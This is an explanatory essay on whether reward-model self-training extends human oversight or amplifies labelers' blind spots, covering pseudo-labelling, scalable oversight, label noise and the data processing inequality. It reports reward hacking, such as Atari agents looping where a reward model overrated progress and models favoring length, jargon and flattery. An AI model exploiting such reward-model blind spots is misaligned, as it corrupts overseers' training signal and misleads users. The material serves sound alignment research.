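# Whether reward-model self-training amplifies human oversight or only its blind spots

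## How a reward model comes to label its own training data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score predicting how much people would like that response. Developers of language models build one because training requires far more judgments than people can give. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train another model. In self-training, the reward model labels pairs of responses that no human has judged, and developers train it again on those labels. Researchers disagree about whether self-training extends human judgment or only copies it, including its mistakes.

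### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons of this kind to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, called them equally good, or declined to compare them. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. With language models, people compare two written answers instead, which usually takes longer because they have to read them.

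To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a hidden positive "strength" for each item. The probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, gives:

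P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. It then predicts that people would choose A with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 101 and 100 also give 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of about 1.39 gives 80%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a less probable choice changes the model more. The change is the same whether the person had a good reason for choosing B or misread it. Christiano and colleagues partly allowed for such errors by assuming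 a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which accounts for occasional slips but not for a labeler who makes the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind.

### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model that writes the responses. It produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (typically proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the standard recipe, which *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, the policy maximizes the score minus a penalty:

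expected score − α × KL(policy, reference model)

The KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same language model before this stage of training. The larger α is, the closer the policy stays to the reference and the less it can change to raise its score.

People see very few of the responses that the policy learns from. Christiano and colleagues gave feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions. They presented this as the point of the method, because using human feedback directly as the reward would be "prohibitively expensive". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the arrangement as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The reward model learns the goal from people, and the policy learns how to achieve it from the reward model.

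### Why human labels run short

A language model can easily write a thousand answers, but a person has to compare them to produce labels. This imbalance is worst for reward models fitted to individual users, which *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies. Only the user can label their own preferences, so a developer has a short history for each person, even though the responses to be compared can come from anywhere. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can gather comparisons for every domain users will ask about, so labels are also limited in breadth.

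Labels also become outdated as the policy changes, because it starts to write different responses and older comparisons cover only the ones it used to write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names two main challenges in collecting preference data today: the cost and operational complexity, and the need to collect it on the outputs of the model being trained. Hurrying the labelers is a poor remedy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people make simple mistakes when they lack time, attention or care, and that knowledge workers increasingly hand their work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of asking a human.

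Research on this shortage is called scalable oversight, a term with two senses. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced the first with the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would be trained on how satisfied the user is after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which do not measure quite the same thing. The problem is then to use limited oversight well, for instance by checking the true objective occasionally and an imperfect proxy often.

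Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set a harder goal of providing labels, reward signals or critiques that stay reliable when the system outperforms its supervisors at most of the relevant skills. They imagine people with no medical training trying to get sound medical advice from a language model. The model has memorized more research than any clinician, but also a good deal that is out of date or debunked, and the people have no straightforward way to tell what is still sound. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the two senses and reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production.

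Self-training addresses the first shortage directly. A reward model that learns from 10,000 human comparisons and then labels 100,000 more pairs saves people a great deal of reading. Self-training helps with the second shortage only if the model's labels can be better than the human labels it learned from.

### The loop

Self-training is much older than language models. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, trace it to papers from the 1960s and call it probably the earliest idea for using unlabeled data in classification. He and colleagues adapted it to reward models, and their version shows the general shape:

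1. Train the reward model on the seed labels, the limited set of human comparisons.
2. Run it over a large pool of pairs that no human has judged, and record the more probable winner of each pair. This record is a pseudo-label. It is also a "hard" label, which means that it names a winner and leaves out whether the probability was 0.51 or 0.99.
3. Keep a pseudo-label only if its probability reaches a confidence threshold, which He and colleagues set at 0.8.
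4. Train again on all the seed labels together with the surviving pseudo-labels.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model, for a preset number of rounds.

Take two unjudged pairs. In the first, the responses score 2.0 and 0.3. The gap of 1.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.85, so the pair enters the training set with the first response as the winner. In the second, the scores are 1.0 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, and the pair stays out. Nobody has checked whether the first label is right. After retraining, the model scores both pairs afresh, and the second may now clear the threshold. (The models that He and colleagues trained this way read both responses at once and output a probability for "A" or "B" instead of scoring each response separately. The threshold works on that probability in the same way.)

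Other versions differ in what they carry from one round to the next, which affects how long a mistake can last. He and colleagues rebuild the set of pseudo-labels from scratch each round, so a wrong one disappears or flips once the model's prediction changes. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) starts from 15% of the human labels and adds each round's selected pseudo-labels to the training data from earlier rounds, so a wrong one stays in. Xu and colleagues replace the pseudo-labels each round and also reset the reward model to random starting values, so an earlier round can influence the next only through the labels it assigned.

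### What happens without a filter

For step 3, which looks like quality control, He and colleagues give another reason. They write that training on every pseudo-label would produce a final model that performs exactly like the initial one. They cite Chapelle and colleagues, whose narrower claim concerns a learner that simply picks whichever model makes the fewest mistakes on its training data.

Such a learner chooses its first model, f₀, because it makes the fewest possible mistakes on the seed labels. This model also makes no mistakes on the pseudo-labels, because they are its own predictions. No other model can make fewer mistakes on the two sets combined, so retraining yields either f₀ or a model that ties with it. Any model that ties must agree with f₀ on every pair in the pool.

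Real reward models minimize the logarithmic loss described earlier, for which the result holds only approximately. A label's pull on the score gap equals the label minus the predicted probability. If the model predicts 0.65 and the training data contain the same 0.65 as a "soft" label, the pull is zero. If the data contain a hard label, which counts as 1, the pull is 0.35 and the gap widens in the same direction. The predictions grow more extreme, but the predicted winners mostly stay the same. Some may change because all pairs share the same model weights, so training on one pair can reverse the prediction for another. It is therefore safer to expect little change than the "identical performance" that He and colleagues predict.

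The proof still holds when the pseudo-labels are filtered by confidence. Every pseudo-label that passes the threshold matches the old model's prediction, so the old model still makes the fewest mistakes on the new training set. But the filter removes the low-confidence pairs, which would otherwise train the model to repeat its first guesses on them. Its predictions on those pairs can then change as it fits the high-confidence pairs more closely.

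Other constraints can have a similar effect. Chapelle and colleagues point to methods that maximize the margin, the distance between the training examples and the boundary that separates the classes. With these methods, self-training pushes the boundary away from the unlabeled points. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), a teacher model labels clean images and a student model must reproduce those labels from distorted versions, so the student has to become consistent in ways that the teacher was not. Beyond such cases, Chapelle and colleagues say, it often seems unclear what self-training is really doing, or which assumption about the data it corresponds to.

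### Two views of the loop

Huang and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all hold that a few human judgments can substitute for many, and the first two groups report reward models that perform nearly as well as ones trained on several times as many human labels. The best argument for this view is that a language model already encodes many distinctions before it is trained on any preference pairs, such as polite and rude, relevant and off-topic, or working and broken code. Human labels need only indicate which distinctions people care about and which side of each they prefer, so the loop does not have to create knowledge of human preferences from nothing. Leike and colleagues similarly suggested in 2018 that an agent that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need far less feedback than one starting from scratch.

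Chapelle and colleagues call the general form of this reasoning the cluster assumption, which holds that cases in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. A few labels can then identify each cluster's class, and the unlabeled cases show where its edges lie. They add that the distribution of the unlabeled cases must carry information about the right labels. Otherwise, self-training does not improve predictions and can make them worse.

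The opposing view is that the loop can only repeat what the model learned from the first labels. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) state this view in its most general form in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. They argue that a model that trains on its own outputs, with no outside signal, cannot systematically gain information about the task and in practice usually loses some.

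One worry is that self-training can multiply labelers' mistakes. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 seed comparisons concern drug doses, and that in 200 of those the labelers, short of time, chose the more confident-sounding answer over the correct one. The reward model learns to prefer confident-sounding answers to dose questions. The pool of 200,000 unjudged pairs contains another 6,000 about doses, and the model picks the confident-sounding answer in most of them, often with high probability, because the pattern in its training data was fairly clear. The 200 human mistakes have led to several thousand new training examples with the same bias, and no pharmacist has checked them.

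He et al. acknowledge that a weak initial model may assign poor pseudo-labels and that the errors could spread through training, but they expect the confidence threshold to reduce the problem substantially. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove for a simplified class of learners that unlabeled data alone cannot in general show whether training on imperfect labels will help, though clean labels can.

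Both views can be right about the same reward model. In the invented case, dose questions make up 3% of the pairs. If accuracy on the other 97% rises from 75% to 80% while accuracy on dose questions falls from 30% to 10%, overall accuracy still rises by more than four points.

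## What counts as amplified oversight and what counts as a blind spot

The claim that self-training amplifies human oversight can mean that the reward model performs as well as one trained on many more human labels, that it is right more often than the people who labeled its training data, or that it is right about cases those people could not judge. Each claim needs its own test, because a model can need fewer labels without being more accurate than its labelers, and it can be more accurate on average while still failing on the cases they could not judge.

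### What each sense of "amplify" would take to prove

The claim that self-training saves labels is the easiest to test. A developer trains one reward model on 10,000 human comparisons plus pseudo-labels and another on 50,000 human comparisons, then scores both on human comparisons that neither has seen. If they score equally well, self-training has saved 40,000 labels. He et al. and Huang et al. make claims of this kind. In an early attempt, described in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues taught agents nine games from up to 6,800 comparisons. They list semi-supervised training of the reward model among several ideas that brought no significant improvement. Their reward model was an image network without a language model's store of concepts, so the failure is only weak evidence against current versions.

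The weakness of this test is that the same kind of labelers supply the answers, so it rewards a model for copying their mistakes. People also often disagree with one another. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online participants to compare responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. The participants agreed with the recorded labels 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

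To show that a reward model outperforms its labelers, researchers must score both against answers that did not come from those labelers. Ibarz and colleagues had such answers because Atari games have a built-in score. They trained some agents on labels computed from that score and others on labels from human contractors. The human labels gave better results only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

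For language models, mathematics and programming come closest to having an answer key. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that language models label conversations in these subjects more reliably than human annotators, who may not be experts in every kind of problem. This is evidence that an AI labeler can outperform people, but not that self-training produces such a labeler, because those models had not learned the task from the annotators they outperformed.

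Safety researchers usually use "amplified oversight" to mean being right where the labelers cannot judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as using AI to "extend the reach of human judgement". Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), has a stricter definition, which requires the feedback on an AI output to be as good as the human could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit. The plan gives the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages, which no lawyer can check quickly. A second AI can point to a few lines that contain a flaw, and the lawyer can judge those.

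In that example a person still makes the judgment, with better information than before, whereas in self-training nobody looks at the new pairs. The DeepMind plan discusses an approach closer to self-training under the heading of "sidestepping" better oversight, in which developers accept a flawed training signal and try to train the model so that it generalizes well anyway. The plan treats improving the signal as more promising, because no good theory yet predicts when a model will generalize well from a flawed one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls semi-supervised learning, which includes self-training, only a first step towards scalable oversight.

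Evidence for this last sense is hard to get, since by definition the labelers cannot check the result. Researchers instead run tests in which they know the answer and the judges do not. They may hide a text from the judges or use a weaker language model as the judge. The DeepMind plan points out that hiding a text does not weaken the judges' reasoning, whereas a future system might also reason better than its judges and be more persuasive. Results so far are mixed even when AI assists a human directly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. It outperformed individual humans, but humans working with it did no better than the model alone.

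### Four faults, and whether more pseudo-labels could repair them

A reward model can give wrong verdicts because its labels contain random errors, because the labels never covered a kind of case, because the labelers were consistently wrong in one direction, or because the model learned a wrong rule from correct labels. The chance that self-training will correct the errors depends on which of these caused them.

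**Random error.** Suppose labelers choose the better answer except when they slip, which happens at random on 10% of pairs. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model then gives the better answer a 0.9 probability of winning, which is a score gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. If labelers slip on 30% of pairs, the probability falls to 0.7 and the gap to about 0.85, but the better answer still scores higher.

Wu tested the effect of random label errors by training reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the two responses' scores halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. Pseudo-labels leave out most of these random errors because the model's prediction for a new pair works like a vote over many similar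 pairs.

With half of the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, but the scores of the reward model trained on it were not random. They correlated with response length at 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels. Pseudo-labels from that model would teach the next one to prefer long answers.

Human mistakes are also less random than the calculation assumes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that variation between labels often has structure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes both noise and structured error. Ratings of greetings and routine facts may carry no signal about what people value, while hurried labelers rely on superficial features, which pushes many labels the same way. The effect of mistakes also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps,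 23% of the smaller model's preferences flipped. Swapping the 30% with the narrowest gaps flipped 40%, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random.

Asking labelers to look again may not help much. On four pairs per participant, Wu showed people the response they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of these swaps. Wu made the swaps deliberately, so 91% is not an error rate for ordinary labels, but it is a bad sign for any plan that relies on people catching their own mistakes.

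**Missing coverage.** If the seed labels contain no questions about tax law, the reward model still scores tax answers. A developer can easily add thousands of tax questions to the pool, but the model will label them using what it learned from other subjects. This works if people's standards carry over, as a preference for clear explanations probably does, but fails if the new subject has its own standards, such as citing the current year's rules. The DeepMind plan argues that no AI judge will generalize perfectly to arbitrary questions, so it needs to be suitably unsure on unfamiliar ones. Policy training also creates such gaps, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests closing them by collecting data repeatedly and writing adversarial prompts. More pseudo-labels may fill a gap correctly, but developers can't tell from the pseudo-labels alone whether they have.

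**Systematic error by the labelers.** The same textbook lists "fluent wrong answer is preferred" as a common error in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of whether people prefer a response. The Atari contractors made a less obvious mistake by favoring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, apparently to encourage it. The reward model learned to assign high reward to those places themselves, and agents got stuck there, repeating fruitless movements.

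More pseudo-labels normally make this fault worse, as in the earlier drug-dose example. But some theorems show that a model can correct its labels if the wrongly labeled cases have enough correctly labeled neighbors.

A reward model can learn the wrong rule from correct labels. If the better answers were usually longer because they contained more information, the model may learn to reward either information or length, since both rules fit the data. The DeepMind plan separates this from the case in which raters themselves like long answers. It also notes that tired raters may fall back on "longer is better", which strengthens the correlation between length and preferred answers.

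Amplified oversight and amplified blind spots look alike from outside. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found correlations between reward and length of about 0.27 to 0.47 in four reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard test. These correlations don't establish the cause, or even whether there is a fault, since longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that reduced the correlation but also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Conflicting labels can also lead a reward model to learn the wrong rules. The Skywork team found that its reward models tended to learn cues such as text format when the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences.

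Pseudo-labels have a real chance of helping here, because the coincidence may not hold in the new pairs. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) tested this on images in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. In one experiment, the color of a digit matched its identity in 95% of the labeled images but was unrelated to it in the unlabeled ones. Self-training raised accuracy on the new images from 82% to 91%. When the match was 97%, the first model relied more on color, and self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%.

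Their analysis explains the reversal. Self-training favors scores that are far from zero. If a model relies mostly on the digit's shape, color only adds noise to its scores, and ignoring color improves them. If it relies mostly on color, relying on color even more is the quickest way to extreme scores. By analogy, self-training might remove a reward model's slight reliance on length if long and short answers in the pool are equally good, but it might strengthen a heavy reliance.

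### A worked example with 1,000 labels

A blind spot is a kind of case on which the reward model is reliably wrong, with no internal sign of the error. Missing coverage, labelers' systematic errors and wrong rules can each create one. Modest random error does not, because it weakens the model's verdicts without reversing them.

A hypothetical example shows how a blind spot can grow while the model improves overall. Of 1,000 seed labels, 900 are on ordinary pairs, and labelers get a random 10% of these wrong. The other 100 are on pairs in which one answer is false but reads better, and labelers choose the false answer 80% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels learns the majority verdict in each group, so it judges all the ordinary pairs correctly and all the others incorrectly.

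| Kind of pair | Seed labels | Correct labels | Correct model verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 810 (90%) | 900 (100%) |
| False answer reads better | 100 | 20 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 830 (83%) | 900 (90%) |

The model has corrected 90 slips and discarded 20 correct labels, for a net gain of 70, or seven percentage points. It outperforms its labelers, scoring 90% to their 83%. But it has also worsened their blind spot, since it never detects well-written falsehoods, whereas the labelers occasionally did.

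A test that uses fresh labels from the same people would hide this. The model agrees with them on 90% of ordinary pairs and 80% of the misleading ones, or 89% overall. A model that always picked the true answer would agree with them on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 20% of the misleading ones, or 83% overall, so the test would score the worse model six points higher.

The model now labels 100,000 new pairs in the same proportions. Its predicted probabilities are about 0.9 on ordinary pairs and 0.8 on misleading ones, so all its labels pass a threshold of 0.8. The new training set contains 10,080 labels in favor of the false answer on misleading pairs, and the same 20 against. If the next model again learns how often each verdict occurs, its confidence rises to 99.8% in the false answer and to 99.9% on ordinary pairs. Accuracy stays at 90% and 0%, but the model has lost nearly all of the difference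 in confidence that might have helped someone notice the problem.

The trade is worth it only if misleading pairs are uncommon enough in use. If they make up a share s of all cases, the model is right on 1 − s of all cases and the labelers on 0.9 − 0.7s, so the model is more accurate when s is below one third. In the example, s starts at one tenth, but policy training tends to raise it, because a policy rewarded for well-written falsehoods will write more of them.

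The example assumes that the model treats the misleading pairs as a separate group, and optimists about self-training can reasonably dispute that. A simpler rule, "the true answer wins", would contradict 170 of the 1,000 labels (the 90 slips and the 80 misjudged falsehoods). The rule with the exception contradicts 110. That is only 60 fewer, so a model with a strong tendency towards simple rules might learn the simpler one anyway and get everything right. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a language model's prior knowledge makes the true rule easier to learn than the labelers' mistake.

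### Five biases in preference models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how far real reward models depart from human judgment on five features: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness. Long answers differ from short ones in many ways besides length, so the researchers built pairs that differ mainly in one feature. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that both sides would carry any marks of rewriting.

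For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the preferred response. Online workers judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about language-processing research. They then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of preference data.

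On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. With 100 pairs per feature, the human figures could be off by eight or nine points, much less than either gap. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the expert judges on more than half of the vagueness pairs. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and structure was the feature with the least disagreement.

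The training data offered a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of two answers used a list, the answer with the list won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and winning was −0.12 for human judges and +0.36 for a reward model. The preference for jargon looks more like a wrong rule learned by the model than a bias copied from labelers, because the labels favored jargon only slightly and people who saw it in isolation mostly rejected it. However, these judges had not labeled the training data, so the original labelers may have liked jargon more.

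The study measures reward models against the human majority, so any bias they share with people counts as agreement. On sycophancy, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. A study designed this way can't establish whether half is too often.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to the losing answer in pairs from the training data, then trained the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Disagreement on length fell by only 3.4 points, and disagreement on structure and sycophancy rose slightly. The researchers attributed those increases to correcting models that had not favored the two features too much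 to begin with.

Average scores on RewardBench, an earlier version of the standard test, hardly changed, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed both the biases and the fix. The researchers had to identify each bias before they could write labels to counter it, and a self-training loop has no step for identifying biases.

### Labels that broke a written rule

A labeler can also go wrong after reading the rule. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) as labelers. Each model read the full text of Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, and ranked candidate responses by how well they fitted it.

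To find out what the rankings rewarded, the researchers used Claude to turn the constitution into 329 specific criteria. Each model then scored the responses on a working set of 89, and a linear formula predicted its rankings from the scores:

reward = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + β₈₉ × score₈₉

A positive β on a bad behavior means the labels reward it. For sycophancy, the grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, got a new response, and checked whether the original verdict was closer to what the user wanted to hear. Deserved praise therefore did not count as sycophancy.

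The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's labels rewarded a behavior that its instructions discouraged. This result holds for only one of three models and concerns AI labels, not human ones. Because the formula's 89 scores overlap, the sign of a weight can also depend on what the other scores already explain. Still, the labeler in self-training is also a model, so the result is a reason not to assume that its labels will follow a written rule. Gaebler and colleagues could at least detect the problem and reverse it. When they penalized sycophancy in the formula and trained all three models on the responses it then selected, the models' ratings of a piece of writing depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it.

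A second experiment in the same paper gives cleaner evidence about systematic error, because the researchers introduced the error themselves. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, where women made up at least 90% of the workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. When a label went against the gender stereotype, the researchers flipped it with a set probability, which they raised in steps from 0 to 1. They trained five ordinary reward models on 400 of these labels and used each to choose training responses for a policy.

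The more labels they flipped, the more often the policies recommended the stereotypical job. The policies also began to recommend films by gender, although nobody had altered any film labels. A labeler's consistent mistake can therefore spread to other kinds of cases. Policies trained with the 89-criterion formula barely changed. Its criteria record whether a response treats men and women differently but not which of them benefits, so the formula could barely represent the stereotype.

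## The argument that self-labeling adds no information

Li and colleagues base their claim that a model cannot gain information from its own outputs on a short mathematical proof. The proof is correct and holds for any number of labels. But it may not describe how developers train reward models, and "no new information" may rule out less than it seems to.

### The data processing inequality

Information here means mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. When two responses are equally likely to be the better one, there is one bit of uncertainty about which is better. A labeler who is always right removes the whole bit, one who is right 90% of the time removes 0.53 bits, and one who tosses a coin removes none.

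Let X be the truth about the task, which for a reward model means which responses really are better. Z_t is the model after t rounds, D_t is the set of labels it assigns, and Z_t+1 is the model that developers train on those labels. The argument has two premises:

1. The model produces D_t from its own weights and random numbers, and from nothing else.
2. The training of Z_t+1 uses D_t and more random numbers, and nothing else.

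If both hold, the truth can influence the new model only by way of the old one:

X → Z_t → D_t → Z_t+1

The data processing inequality is a standard theorem about chains like this. It states that information about the first item cannot grow along the chain:

I(X; Z_t+1) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

To prove it, take the information that both models together carry about X, and count it in two different orders (the vertical bar means "given"):

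I(X; Z_t, Z_t+1) = I(X; Z_t) + I(X; Z_t+1 | Z_t)

I(X; Z_t, Z_t+1) = I(X; Z_t+1) + I(X; Z_t | Z_t+1)

The last term of the first line is zero, because the new model has nothing to add about X for someone who already has the old one. Setting the two lines equal gives:

I(X; Z_t+1) = I(X; Z_t) − I(X; Z_t | Z_t+1)

The subtracted term is the information that the old model had and the new one lost. It can't be negative, which completes the proof. For example, if a labeler is right 90% of the time and someone miscopies a random 10% of the labels, the copy is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits per label instead of 0.53.

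Li and colleagues call a loop information-closed when the premises hold. It is information-open when some outside signal S, such as a proof checker's output or a program's test results, carries information about X that the training data lack. In an open loop, the new model can have as much as I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t) of information about X. Li and colleagues also list frozen judges as possible outside signals. A frozen copy of the first reward model could limit drift because it is stable, but it would add no information, since all its information came from data that the developer already had.

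They also claim, though the proof doesn't cover this, that finite samples and imperfect training usually make a closed loop lose information, so performance degrades. But even an unavoidable loss can be negligible. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) works out a very simple case in which each generation consists of N random draws from the one before. On average, each generation loses a fraction 1/N of its diversity, measured as the chance that two draws differ. With 100,000 draws, five generations lose about 0.005%. Training a neural network is messier than this example.

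### A judge that came to reject nearly everything

Li and colleagues saw a much larger loss in their own ongoing work. Their judge model decided whether responses met requirements such as being concise or following a requested format. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no independent list to check them against. As they repeatedly retrained it on its own earlier verdicts, the share of responses it accepted fell in every round until it rejected nearly all of them. The responses stayed the same, so only the judge had changed. Its critiques looked plausible in each round, so someone who read just one round would have had little reason to worry.

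A judge that rejects everything gives good and bad responses the same verdict, so its verdicts carry no information. The inequality allows this outcome but didn't predict it, since it equally allows a judge that never changes or one that ends up accepting everything.

A reward model that compares pairs can't fail in quite this way, because it has to pick a winner, and lowering all its scores equally changes none of its preferences. The nearest equivalent would be a drift towards some feature on which the two responses differ, such as length. Li and colleagues describe a judge that learned such a shortcut from correct labels. All the correct solutions in its training data came from a family of models that wrote at length, and all the incorrect ones came from a terse family, so the judge learned to recognize length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced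 test stopped improving, and the problem went away once the researchers rebalanced the sources. That loop was information-open, so openness alone does not prevent a model from learning a shortcut.

### What the seed model has not yet used

The inequality's upper bound is much higher than it looks, because I(X; Z_t) includes all the information about the task that anyone could extract from the model's weights with unlimited computation. This includes the distinctions a language model learns in pretraining. After 10,000 comparisons, a reward model's scores may reflect only a small part of them.

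Zenil and colleagues illustrate the gap between having information and being able to use it with a list of 1,024 positions that contains a single 1 among zeros. The list fully determines where the 1 is, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who can inspect only the first 512 positions gets 5.5 bits on average, while someone who inspects them all gets 10. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on the observer's computing power, and by that measure computation can create information. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) cites a similar reading of self-improvement in language models, in which the gains are computational rather than statistical, meaning that good answers become easier to draw from a model that could already produce them.

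Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cite AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play using only the rules of its games and no human data. The example shows how much computation can draw out of a short description, but it is a weak precedent for self-labeling because a reward model that labels its own data has no outside check on those labels. In a game, as Zenil and colleagues point out, the rules determine who won, whatever the player expected.

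The first premise also tends to be false in reward-model training. The prompts often come from users and the responses from other models, so the unlabeled pool can contain information that the reward model lacks. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) shows how this can help. It studies two classes of points, each scattered around its own center. No processing of the points can reduce the errors of the best possible classifier, but some processing step always reduces the errors of a classifier that has to estimate the centers from a finite number of labels. Unlabeled points are enough to learn that step, because they reveal the line along which the two centers lie. The classifier can then ignore many directions that contain only noise.

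The gain can be large. With 1,000 dimensions, 10 labels per class and a separation parameter of 4, the formula gives an error rate of about 30%. If the processing step keeps 100 dimensions, including the one that matters, the error rate falls to about 10%. The best possible classifier would have an error rate of 2.3%. The labels are still needed because the unlabeled points show where the line is but not which end belongs to which class.

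### Drawing out what pretraining left behind

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that language models hold unused knowledge of human preferences. Its method starts with a few random labels and searches for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It also enforces simple consistency rules, such as that two responses cannot each be better than the other. On a set of paired assistant responses, a Llama model trained on these labels reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the same model trained on human labels. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote of four people, whereas each human training label came from one person.

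A second experiment by Wen and colleagues shows the method's limit. They built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in pretraining could have revealed that arbitrary preference. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to a reward model for moral judgments and reports 71.3–75.4% accuracy, close to a version trained on human labels. This is consistent with the poem result, since people write about moral judgments at length and pretraining would have included that writing.

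In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed nearly everything else that might explain such gains. They had base language models write about 5 million tokens of text with no prompt, then trained the models on that text without a filter, a reward model or a task description. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, improved at reasoning, mathematics and code. Training on the same amount of ordinary public text did not have that effect. Some gains were brief. On one set of grade-school math problems, accuracy spiked early and then fell back towards its starting level.

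After the same procedure, LLaMA-3.2-1B improved only on multiple-choice comprehension tests. It did not improve at mathematics, and it became substantially worse at code. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that self-training amplifies abilities already acquired in pretraining but does not reliably create missing ones. The small Qwen model learned most when the training text was its own, less when it came from a larger model of the same generation, and less still when it came from a newer and more capable Qwen model. Text from LLaMA helped least and often did harm.

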